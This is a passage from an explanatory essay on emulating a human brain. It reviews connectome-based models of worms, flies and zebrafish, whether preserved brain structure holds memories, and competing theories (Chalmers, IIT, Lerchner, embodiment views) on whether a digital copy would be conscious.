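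The worm and fly results differ partly because researchers asked different questions. Randi and colleagues compared the strength of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons, whereas most of the fly predictions were about whether a neuron or muscle would respond at all, along short, well-studied pathways with a known input and output. Shiu and colleagues say that exact firing rates in their model are unlikely to be accurate. The animals also differ. Peptides can spread quickly through a worm's tiny body, but distance may make them slower or weaker in a larger brain. The worm may therefore exaggerate the problem for Ruth's brain, but mammals also have neuropeptides and receptors for them, including in the cortex, so it would be rash to assume the problem goes away.

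Other researchers have since used the fly model to identify neurons that stop a fly from walking when it finds food. The connectome leaves other questions open, including how far signals spread through the brain. Some analyses found short routes between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which might mean that information spreads widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modeled how activity develops over time and reached a different picture, in which small groups of neurons work largely independently and stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. It concludes that only experiments that disturb the brain can determine how far signals travel.

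### The same wiring with different activity

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their visual model with the same wiring and on the same task, and many neurons behaved differently from one version to another. In real flies, T4c neurons detect upward motion. In the model, they preferred upward motion in some versions, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The correctly tuned group had the lowest error, but it was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group with the opposite tuning.

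Two networks with the same wiring and the same output can respond differently to a drug. Suppose each network is a chain of two neurons. The first multiplies its input by a and the second multiplies what it receives by b, so the output is ab times the input. One network has a = 2 and b = 3, and the other has a = 3 and b = 2. For an input of 1, both give 6, but the first neuron's activity is 2 in one network and 3 in the other. If a drug adds 1 to that activity, the first network gives 3 × 3 = 9 and the second gives 4 × 2 = 8.

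In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar published a general study of this problem using artificial networks whose properties and activity they knew completely. One network, the teacher, represented the real brain. A second, the student, had the same connections, but they treated properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input, as unknown. When they trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, it often succeeded with different internal activity. The connectome and the behaviour together were therefore not enough to determine the neurons' activity.

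They fixed this by recording some of the teacher's neurons and training the student to match those as well. Once they had recorded enough, the student's other neurons also matched the teacher's. The number required depended mainly on how complex the activity was and much less on how many neurons there were. If the activity of a thousand neurons consists of combinations of ten basic patterns, recording a number closer to ten than to a thousand may be enough. The same thing happens in the chain of two neurons, where recording the first neuron gives a, and the known output then gives b. It also happens in the fly model, where choosing the versions with the right tuning in T4c also gives the right tuning in two other types of neuron, Mi4 and Mi9.

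This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to emulate a brain without recording all of it. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar gave the student a complete and correct set of connections, so their result does not cover a brain that also uses connections missing from the map, like those from RID in the worm. The recordings must also come from a living brain, so somebody would have to record Ruth's neurons before the scan. The number of basic patterns depends on what she is doing, so recordings made while she reads in a scanner might not be enough to predict how her neurons behave when she is frightened.

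Applying the same change to every neuron can also reveal hidden differences between them. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes neurons that behave the same in isolation despite having very different internal properties. Making the same change to their connections produces responses that vary widely and are hard to predict.

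The number of circuits that count as equivalent also depends on how much error people accept. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes a search for the smallest group of neurons that can still perform a task in a model built from a connectome. Only one of the circuits the search found met an error tolerance of 0.05, but at least three, each with 148 or 149 neurons, met a tolerance of 0.10. Removing one neuron from the best circuit ruined its performance, raising the error to 0.912, but replacing that neuron with another brought the error down to 0.078. Whether the neuron was indispensable therefore depended on the tolerance.

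### Models with bodies

A model that controls a body is easier to appreciate than a table of firing rates, but it is also easier to overrate. Shiu's team studied feeding partly because the connectome covers the whole pathway, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons. Many other movements depend on neurons that run from the brain down to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and the connectome covers only part of each of these neurons. To make a simulated fly walk using the brain model, a programmer has to get the missing stages from somewhere else. If the programmer writes a routine that turns a simple "go" signal into coordinated movement of six legs, the routine produces the walking and the emulated brain only starts it.

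Anyone who claims to have put an emulated fly into a virtual body should be able to say which parts came from the connectome, which they fitted to recordings, and which they wrote themselves. Shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, is a good check. If the virtual fly walks just as well with shuffled wiring, its walking is not evidence that the wiring is right. A newer connectome that covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly should leave less for programmers to invent.

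Zebrafish larvae are an intermediate case, with about 100,000 neurons in a transparent brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on partial connectomes have accurately predicted the neural activity that holds a larva's eyes in position, and that models with simulated bodies have reproduced its tendency to swim along with a moving background. Each model covers one ability, so its success does not show that it could also reproduce hunting, learning or sleep.

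### How much researchers can record

No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts reach about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm. Most of these recordings track calcium, usually between one and 30 times a second, which is too slow to catch every signal a neuron sends. They last minutes or hours, and researchers often have to hold the animal's head still. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain.

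Chemical signals are even harder to capture, since researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of substances that modify how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes neuropeptides. They also note that activity recordings and a wiring map from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Most models combine one animal's wiring with another's activity, which is acceptable for studying what members of a species have in common but would not be adequate for copying a person.

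Maps of brain structure are improving much faster than recordings of brain activity. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Technicians can work on preserved tissue for as long as they need, but a living brain can tolerate only limited light, heat and surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will map ever larger brains while being able to record only a small share of their neurons. If they are right, future archives will mostly hold brains whose structure people know in detail but whose activity nobody measured.

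Some researchers propose to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply the rules to mammals. This requires extrapolating between species, which has caused problems in drug research with rats. The worm C. elegans is the best place to find out how much detail is enough, but many of its neurons use graded signals rather than the all-or-nothing spikes common in mammals, and it may rely unusually heavily on signals outside synapses.

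The field also lacks agreed standards for judging an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call for tests of how an emulation behaves in a body and responds to deliberate disturbances, as well as how well it predicts activity. They list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), gap junctions, particular proteins and neuromodulators among the features whose importance is still poorly understood. They leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality, so meeting all their standards would not show that a model had kept what people valued in the original.

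### Whether static structure holds memories

Research on memory comes closest to what Ruth's family would want to preserve. Heart surgery gives one good reason to think that her memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that this activity stops in the brain, and patients can wake with their long-term memories intact. Something that persists without electrical activity must therefore store those memories. But cooling leaves the brain's molecules in place as well as its connections, so these operations do not show whether a map of the connections alone would be enough.

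Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in a study published in 2025. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of the synapses. The respondents did not clearly agree on which physical features, or what level of detail, a record would have to include. Their median estimate was about 40 per cent for the chance that someone could in principle extract at least some long-term memories from a static picture of the brain's structure, and about the same for the chance that someone could in principle create a successful emulation from a preserved brain. The median estimates for when emulation would be achieved were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for people.

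These figures are opinions, and a median of 40 per cent does not mean that 40 per cent of a person's memories would survive. They suggest that many specialists take the possibility seriously, but that few could honestly promise Ruth it would work. The figures also concern preserved structure, and a scan may miss features that the tissue still holds.

Extracting a memory would also give many people less than they want. If someone could read from Ruth's scan that she once had a dog called Bruno, they would have recovered a fact, much as they might from her diary. Her son might want a copy that brought up the dog unprompted, told the story as she used to, and still avoided the street where it died. The recovered structure would then have to work in a running model as it did in her brain, and no one has yet fully tested this in any animal. Researchers could test it in worms, which can learn to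 approach a smell they associate with food. They could train some worms and not others, map their nervous systems, and have colleagues build the models without knowing which worms had been trained. If only the models of trained worms approached the smell, that would be direct evidence that a map had preserved something an individual had learned.

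## Which causal structure consciousness depends on

A model worm that crawled towards the right smell would have kept something the original worm had learned. Its makers would still not know whether the model experienced the smell, or even whether the original had. This matters much more for Ruth, because part of her value lies in what she experiences. To know whether a copy had kept that part, people would need to know which features of a brain produce experience, and the main theories disagree about this. An emulation of Ruth could have everything that experience requires according to one theory but lack something essential according to another.

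### Simulated rain and simulated arithmetic

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them wet. He thought that, in the same way, a program that calculated everything Ruth's neurons did would describe her thinking without doing any. In his view, brains produce minds through their physical powers, and running a program does not give a machine those powers. He meant this to apply to every program, however detailed, so it covers emulations too.

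Functionalists reply that simulating some things is enough to produce them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 gets 42, and so has added the numbers. Adding means getting from the right inputs to the right output by suitable steps, and machines made of many materials can do that. Likewise, two simulated players can play a real game of chess. Wetness, by contrast, depends on how water molecules cling to a surface, so nothing without such molecules can be wet in that way.

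Neither comparison shows whether consciousness is more like rain or addition. Kanai and Ma's theorem doesn't either, because it covers only properties that depend on organization alone. Searle later questioned even the addition example, arguing that a machine computes only relative to someone who interprets it.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tried to break this stalemate by defending a principle of organizational invariance. It says that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. Qualia are the felt qualities of those experiences, such as the way red looks. A description of a system's functional organization lists its components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on the inputs, but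 not what the components are made of. The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin does not share her waking sister's experiences.

Opponents often answer with outlandish cases. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China signalling to one another to reproduce the organization of a brain, and Searle suggested water pipes. It seems absurd that either system would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a system of a hundred billion neurons should feel anything, even though it does.

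He therefore argues from the gradual replacement of neurons. When Dave uploaded himself gradually, the issue was whether he would survive. Here it is whether the resulting system has any experience. The fading qualia argument has seven steps:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has exactly Ruth's functional organization but no experience.
2. Someone could get from Ruth to Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. Every system along the way has the same organization, so it speaks, acts and judges as Ruth would.
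3. Since Ruth is conscious and Robot is not, experience must either stop suddenly along the way or fade.
4. If it stops suddenly, then swapping one neuron for a chip and back could switch a whole field of experience off and on. No known law of nature contains a break of this kind.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle, Joe, is conscious but has only faint experiences. He sees pale pink where Ruth would see bright red, but judges with a clear head that he is seeing bright red.
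6. Conscious, rational beings whose minds are working normally are not so badly wrong about their own experience.
7. So Robot, as first described, is probably impossible, and a silicon system with Ruth's organization would have experiences.

Chalmers accepts that Joe is logically possible. He argues only that we have good reason not to expect such a being in the actual world.

In Searle's version, the patient realizes midway through the process that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in this system could account for the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the horror to the chips.

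The fading argument shows at most that Robot has experiences of some kind. It leaves open whether Robot sees blue where Ruth sees red. For this, Chalmers uses the dancing qualia argument:

1. Suppose that two systems have the same organization, but one sees an apple as red and the other sees it as blue.
2. Someone could turn the first into the second by replacing a tenth of it at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these replacements must change the colour noticeably.
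3. Instead of making that replacement permanently, a surgeon installs the silicon circuit beside the neurons it copies, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.
4. Flipping the switch changes the colour the person sees, and flipping it repeatedly makes the colour dance back and forth.
5. The person's organization never changes, so she notices nothing, even if she is paying full attention to the apple.
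6. It is very hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change.
7. So systems with the same organization probably have the same experiences.

Chalmers adds that if such changes in experience could go unnoticed, they might be happening to everybody all the time. The molecules in a neuron change constantly while its function stays the same, so someone who thinks the material matters needs to explain why silicon would alter experience when these molecular changes don't.

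Actually building the switch would not convert a sceptic. As Chalmers says, everyone knows in advance that the person will report no change.

### Doubts about the replacement arguments

Patients with Anton syndrome are badly wrong about their own experience: they are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because the patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as Ruth. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's reply that Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, which sounds like an impairment. Joe counts as healthy only if having a healthy person's organization is enough to be healthy, and assuming this begs the question against someone who thinks that the material matters.

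Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would fail to detect the flip of the switch. One reason to agree is that introspection is something a brain does, and the surgeon has designed the two circuits to send the rest of the brain identical signals. If experience also depended on the circuits' material, introspection could not detect that difference. Accepting this reply would mean that people could not rule out unnoticed changes in their own experience. In 1995 Chalmers called the dancing argument more powerful than the fading argument, but according to Mogensen he now thinks the fading argument is stronger.

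Mogensen himself challenges the assumption that somewhere in the middle there is a Joe who is definitely conscious and definitely has faint experiences. He compares the process to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point there is no definite answer to whether a bronze statue of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else.

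Suppose that seeing a red apple just is a certain pattern of activity across a living brain, in the way that water is H₂O. When chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of brain activity. Halfway through the replacement, it is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has Ruth's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. This means that no conscious being ever has a faint experience and misjudges it, and that there is no particular neuron whose replacement definitely ends the experience.

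This reply assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases, which is one of two assumptions it needs that Mogensen admits are controversial. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that it can. But Mogensen points out that evolution led from single cells to people by tiny steps, so it is also hard to believe that consciousness had a sharp first moment.

The other assumption concerns how the parts of an experience fit together. Suppose surgeons start with all the neurons that handle vision and leave the rest alone. We would expect the patient to lose her visual experience, keep her hearing, and be bizarrely unaware that anything was missing, which would bring back the problem of Joe. Mogensen has to deny this. On his account, the activity behind hearing produces experience only as part of a larger whole, so whether she sees and whether she hears become indeterminate at the same time.

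Mogensen also has an answer for people who think that every vague word has a sharp boundary, even if nobody can find it. They have to accept that replacing one neuron could end a vivid experience. He imagines writing the same sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter and vanishes, but the socks it describes never get paler. Experience might likewise represent bright colours until it stops.

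Someone who believes that the material of a brain matters can therefore describe every stage of the replacement without saying anything very strange. This weakens the argument, which relied mostly on the claim that they couldn't, but it doesn't show that the material matters.

Both of Chalmers's arguments also assume that a chip can do a neuron's job. He equips his chips to take in and give out chemicals as well as electrical signals, and says that the brain's glial cells, if they matter, would need replacements too. He adds that his principle would be true even if silicon could not do all this, because it concerns only systems that share the brain's organization. Mogensen agrees that the principle is conditional, and notes that it is compatible with the possibility, raised by Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, that only a system of neurons, glia and the like could have a brain's organization.

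Organizational invariance could therefore be true and still not help Ruth's family. The worm's neuron RID affects other cells through peptides that its wiring map doesn't show, so a chip that copied only RID's synapses would not reproduce all of RID's effects. An emulation built from synapses alone would not have the worm's organization, so the principle gives no reason to think it would share the worm's experiences, if the worm has any. Similarly, the 50 versions of the fly's visual system had the same wiring but different activity. They differ in organization at the level of neurons, so the principle does not imply that they are alike in experience.

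### Integrated information theory

Chalmers extends his argument from chips to a case in which a tiny person replaces each neuron. One of these people then gradually takes over the work of all the others, keeping written notes on the state of each neuron. He thinks the whole system would still have the original's experiences, though the person doing the work would not. An ordinary computer runs an emulation in much the same way. Its processor works through the simulated neurons and stores their states in memory.

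The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) implies that this would not preserve the experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from experience itself and list five properties that they think every possible experience has: it exists for whoever has it, is specific, is a unified whole, has definite limits, and has a structure. They then look for a physical system with matching properties, defined by how the system's parts affect one another.

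Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine can illustrate what unity means here. If its input stays at 0, x and y swap values at each step, so the state (0,1) always leads to (1,0). If we replace the influence of x on y with a coin toss, the new x is still certain to be 1, but the new y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The cut has destroyed one bit of information about the next state. In a different machine, where each bit keeps its own value, a cut between the bits destroys no information. According to IIT, the first machine is one system and the second is two.

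The theory's measure of this unity, φ (phi), is based on what a system loses when cut at its weakest point. When several overlapping groups of parts have some unity, only the one with the highest φ counts as conscious. That group's cause–effect structure is the complete pattern of how its parts, singly and in combination, constrain one another. Albantakis and colleagues propose that an experience is identical to such a structure.

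A system with feedback can therefore have experience while another system that does the same things has none. The unfolded version of the two-bit machine has no feedback, so its φ is zero.

### A computer that simulates a small system

Ordinary computers contain feedback, so it is harder to work out what IIT implies about them. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues studied pairs of very small systems. One member of each pair was a simple network of Boolean units, which are either on or off. The other was a basic stored-program computer, made of the same kind of units, that simulated the network. The computer matched the network's function completely, but Findlay and colleagues applied IIT to both and concluded that they were not equivalent in experience.

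In the two-bit machine, x and y act directly on each other, but in a computer that simulates it, their values sit in separate memory cells that do not. The processor, driven by a clock, fetches an instruction, reads one cell, and writes the result to another. At any moment, most of the computer's parts depend on only a few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a discussion of IIT, concludes that such a computer would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own rather than form a single causal whole.

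Loading a different program does not help, because it changes the memory's contents but not the wiring. So Findlay and colleagues found that their conclusion did not depend on what the simulated network did. They think a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without reproducing the person's experience.

This standard is more demanding than the tests that the two-register machine passed. An experimenter could set the memory cell for y to 0, and the computer would respond as the original would. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that two systems can go through the same sequence of overall states and still have different cause–effect structures. Even if a team showed that every variable in Ruth's emulation responded correctly to interventions, a supporter of IIT would still want to see the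 computer's circuit diagram.

However, *What we are is more than what we do* says that the material makes no difference, so an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Ruth's family might therefore need special hardware, perhaps with a physical component for each neuron and a physical link for each connection.

All of these conclusions depend on the theory's premises. Even if experience is unified, that unity need not belong to a machine's smallest physical parts. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from experience to physical properties as an "inference to a good explanation", not a deduction. A functionalist can look for the unity in the running emulation, where each simulated neuron affects the others as it would in the brain. The case against computers requires the unity to lie in the transistors, but introspection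 can't reveal whether it lies there or in the pattern they carry out.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) questions how integrated information theory (IIT) treats its starting point, that people know for certain they are conscious. Shanahan imagines that tiny robots secretly replace Tononi's neurons with a simulation on an outside computer. This Twin Tononi goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. When somebody shows him what is in his head, he will hardly deny his own experience, so he will have to abandon the theory. The real Tononi must say that his twin is wrong about being conscious. But the real Tononi did not become certain of his own consciousness by measuring φ, and matching chains of causes lead both men to say the same words. It is therefore hard to see why only the real Tononi's certainty should count as knowledge.

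Shanahan adds an offer in which Tononi would receive 10,000 dollars to become a simulation, be tortured, and then return to his biological brain with no memory of it. If IIT is right, Tononi would earn the money without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. He is probably right, though even someone who is 90 per cent sure of the theory could sensibly refuse because of the 10 per cent chance that it is wrong. A supporter of IIT can also accept that the twin is mistaken, just as an opponent of Chalmers can accept that Joe is. This makes the theory less appealing but not inconsistent.

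### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Supporters of IIT think that an ordinary computer has the wrong causal structure for consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the broader claim that symbolic computation is a description somebody gives of a physical process, not an intrinsic physical process itself. He says that functionalists confuse the description with the thing described.

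Lerchner starts from the standard account of implementation, in which a machine's physical states change in step with the states of a computation. That account needs a mapping from physical states to abstract ones, and he argues that the machine itself does not contain it. For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts physically changes the machine, but an engineer treats both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner grants that a transistor can settle into stable levels without anyone's help, which he calls discretization. But he argues that assigning those levels to a fixed set of symbols is a separate act, which he calls alphabetization. This requires a mapmaker, meaning a living agent who already has experiences and concepts.

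In his view, concepts come from experience. A person has to see red things before she can pick out what they share and form the concept of red. He concludes that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation, so explaining consciousness by computation reverses the order.

One of his examples is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series represents a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of stock prices. The laws of physics fix the voltages, but he thinks nothing about the voltages makes one reading the right one.

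Lerchner then distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. A simulation manipulates symbols to track a process, while an instantiation reproduces its physical dynamics. Under these definitions, an emulation on a digital computer is only a simulation. For example, a graphics chip can model photosynthesis accurately without making any glucose. Lerchner thinks Chalmers's chips also only simulate neurons, because he takes them to copy a neuron's electrical firing and remove its metabolism. On his account, the qualia fade because the surgeon has removed what produced them.

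He allows that an artificial system might have experiences without being alive, but they would be due to its physical constitution and never to its program. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defends a similar position and finds earlier versions of it in Searle and several others.

### Whether a machine's states are its own

Functionalism doesn't require voltages to have a meaning, even though only an interpreter can give them one. For example, a device might have two inputs and one output, which is high only when both inputs are high. An engineer who reads high as 1 will call it an AND gate, because it gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Another engineer who reads high as 0 will call it an OR gate, because it gives 1 if either input is 1. The name depends on the reader, but the output would depend on the inputs in the same way even if nobody had ever looked at the device.

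Chalmers defines a system's functional organization entirely by how its states depend on one another, without specifying what those states are. His principle therefore requires stable physical states that affect one another, which Lerchner accepts, but it does not require anyone to treat them as symbols. Kanai and Ma similarly require that the states in a correspondence belong to the system itself and that relabelling them make no difference.

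Deciding which physical states to group together is harder. Suppose the device has three stable voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. If an observer counts the middle voltage as low, the output is high only when both inputs are high. If she counts it as high, the output is high when at least one input is. Both groupings give perfectly regular rules. Bishop similarly argues that physical facts alone do not determine how to divide a system into states or where its boundaries lie.

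A functionalist can answer that the description with three voltages is the complete one and contains the other two. But a brain has many legitimate levels of description, and neither Chalmers nor Kanai and Ma have a rule for picking the one on which experience depends. This gap in functionalism supports a weaker conclusion than Lerchner's, because not knowing which organization matters does not mean that a system has none until somebody interprets it.

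*Computation in Context* (2024) accepts that people ascribe computations relative to a context, but argues that once they have settled on a way of regarding a system, whether the system carries out a given computation is a substantive question. This may be enough for computer science, but it is less useful for consciousness, since whether a copy of Ruth is in pain can't depend on how someone chooses to regard the copy.

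Another of Lerchner's arguments seems to apply equally to brains. He says that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold and not because anything hurts, so the content of a computation has no causal power. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would answer that experience in a living brain consists of the physical dynamics, and so is one of the causes. A functionalist can say the same about a chip, whose dynamics are just as physical. To rule this out, Lerchner would have to identify which dynamics constitute experience and show that no chip running a program has them. He mentions metabolism and thermodynamic organization, but says that his argument doesn't require a complete theory of consciousness.

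His account of concepts also relies on premises that a functionalist has no reason to accept. On this account, only a being with experiences can have concepts, and only a being with concepts can make something a computation, so computation cannot come before experience. But the planets moved in orbits before anyone had the concept of an orbit, and a functionalist can say that a physical system likewise computes before anyone has the concepts to describe it.

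Lerchner's discussion of artificial hearts is useful whichever side is right. A real heart pumps blood, but it also releases hormones and exchanges signals with the nervous system, and he reports that patients with mechanical hearts often have subtle problems as a result. The engineers copied the function they had in mind and left out others. A functionalist would add the missing functions, as Chalmers does when he gives his chips chemical outputs, but somebody first has to discover that they are missing.

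### What each theory requires of a copy

Even people who think the mind is a kind of computation can disagree about what a copy must preserve. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 14 challenges to the idea of digital consciousness, illustrates this with two methods of sorting a list. Bubble sort and merge sort turn a jumbled list into the same ordered one by different steps. Someone who thinks only inputs and outputs matter will treat the two methods as equivalent, but someone who thinks the steps matter will not.

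Other challenges in the survey concern features that a digital computer can calculate but may not have. If consciousness requires analog processing, in which quantities vary continuously, a digital emulation could approximate a brain to any degree of precision and still not be conscious. The same could be true if consciousness depends on the shape of the brain's electromagnetic field. Campero and colleagues also separate claims that computation isn't enough for consciousness from claims that digital consciousness is unlikely or impossible, because people can accept one without the others.

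Global workspace theory is much more favourable to ordinary computers. It holds that information becomes conscious when a system selects it and makes it widely available to other processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says that conventional systems could apparently have such features. Biological naturalism, which Seth discusses in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, is at the opposite extreme because it holds that consciousness requires a living substrate.

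The table compares what these theories imply for a conventional digital emulation, meaning a program that runs on an ordinary computer.

| Theory | What a copy must preserve | Could a conventional digital emulation do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Input–output functionalism | The right response to every input | Yes, if a computer can calculate the responses |
| Organizational invariance (Chalmers) | Causal organization, in enough detail to fix behaviour | Yes, if it includes every component that matters |
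| Global workspace theory | The selection and wide distribution of information | Apparently yes |
| Analog theories | Continuously varying processes | No, it could only approximate them |
| Integrated information theory (Albantakis and colleagues) | The cause–effect structure of the physical parts | No, but special hardware might |
| Physical constitution (Lerchner) | The physical dynamics that make up experience | No |
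| Neural pattern theory, as Mogensen sketches it | A brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue | No |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | A living substrate | No |

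## Whether the body and its chemistry must be copied too

An emulation of Ruth's brain would have no heartbeat, hormones or stomach unless somebody added them. Almost everyone who writes about minds agrees that the body matters to experience, but they mean different things by this. Some mean that Ruth's body affects what she feels, others that she could not go on feeling anything without it, and others that it is part of the feeling itself. The word "embodiment" covers all three claims, which makes it easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another.

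### Three claims about embodiment

When a guitarist plucks a string, her finger starts the vibration and determines how loud it is. The tuning pegs keep the string tight, which it must be to vibrate. A machine could do the plucking and a clamp could replace the pegs, but nothing could replace the string's movement, because that movement is the vibration.

The causal claim about embodiment is that Ruth's body causes and shapes her experience, as when hunger makes her irritable. On this claim, the body is like the finger that plucks a string. The sustaining claim is that her experience would stop if nothing did the body's work, which makes the body like the pegs that hold the string taut. The constitutive claim is that the body is part of what her experience consists in, like the string itself.

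The constitutive claim has two versions. In the organizational version, experience consists in a pattern of activity across the brain and body together. In the living version, it consists partly in the processes of life, such as metabolism, the chemical reactions by which cells get energy and rebuild themselves. According to *The essential embodiment thesis* (Maiese, 2011), the prevailing view in philosophy and the mind sciences is that mental life depends on the rest of the body only as an instrument, which is incompatible with both versions.

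The claims have different implications for an emulation of the brain alone, one with a simulated body, and one connected to a robot.

| Claim | Brain alone | With a simulated body | In a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Could have experiences, but they would differ from Ruth's | Could be like Ruth's if the body sends the right signals | Could be like Ruth's if the robot sends the right signals |
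| Sustaining | Fails, unless something else does the body's work | Could succeed | Could succeed if the robot does the body's work |
| Constitutive, organizational | Lacks part of the pattern | Could succeed if the program includes the whole pattern | Could succeed if the robot supplies the rest of the pattern |
| Constitutive, living | Fails | Fails, because simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive | Fails, unless the machine is in the relevant sense alive |

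A robot is not automatically closer to Ruth than a simulated body. The robot may have legs and cameras but nothing that corresponds to a liver, while a good simulation of her body could send the emulated brain all the hormones her own brain used to receive.

Even a brain-only emulation has to include some effects of the body. How readily a neuron fires depends on temperature, blood sugar and hormones, so the program needs a level for each, even if only implicitly. If those levels never change, the simulated Ruth in effect has a body that never gets hungry or tired.

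### What a brain in a vat would need

Philosophers have long imagined surgeons removing a brain, keeping it alive in a vat, and connecting its nerves to a computer that sends the signals it used to receive. Many people find it obvious that the brain's owner would notice no difference. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, examine what the vat would have to do.

A vat for a living brain would need a fluid to float the brain in and carry away waste, and a pump to deliver oxygen and glucose. The flow would have to vary, because blood flow in each part of the brain increases when the neurons there become more active. The brain also helps control its own glucose supply. When it needs more, it makes the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, and the pancreas releases less insulin. Blood sugar rises, and the cortisol travels back to the brain, where it helps regulate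 later hormone release. The vat would need something that does the work of those glands and responds to the brain as they do.

The senses and muscles add more requirements. A device that stimulated Ruth's optic nerve would have to change the picture whenever her brain tried to move her eyes. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, the feeding muscles respond slowly, and their response depends on their recent activity, so nerves and muscles together determine the movement.

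Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that any working vat would be a surrogate body, able to regulate itself, sense and act in the world, and respond to the brain's control. This is a good case for the sustaining claim, at least for living brains, but they also want to support the constitutive claim. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), Thompson and Cosmelli ask whether the body belongs to the "minimal realizing system" for experience, the smallest system that can produce it.

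They argue that the vat story makes the body look like mere support because it assumes that everything in the brain could stay the same without a body. They think that if the brain processes that matter for consciousness cannot occur without a body, we have reason to believe the body is part of what realizes consciousness. They add that nobody has clear criteria for separating what constitutes experience from what only causes it. Brain and body are so closely connected that any change in the neurons also changes the body, so an experimenter could not switch experience on and off by altering the neurons alone.

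But pegs are not part of a string's vibration, even though the string can't vibrate without them or something like them. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are causally connected. The connections between brain and body are also easier to break than the argument suggests. Medical researchers can hold a volunteer's blood sugar constant by measuring it every few minutes and adjusting a glucose drip, while the volunteer's brain continues to change. This breaks only one of many loops, but it shows that researchers can study them one at a time.

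The idea of a surrogate body also counts against the version of the constitutive claim that requires a living body. If a machine that did the body's work would be enough, then experience doesn't require the body's own flesh. The analysis gives anyone copying Ruth a list of things that a model of her neurons leaves out.

### From regulating a body to being alive

Seth tries to explain why life in particular might matter. His biological naturalism holds that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. His argument starts with how a body regulates itself. To stay alive, Ruth's body has to keep its temperature, blood pressure and chemistry within limits, and it often does this by making changes before a problem arises. For example, her blood pressure rises briefly as she stands up, which prevents her from fainting.

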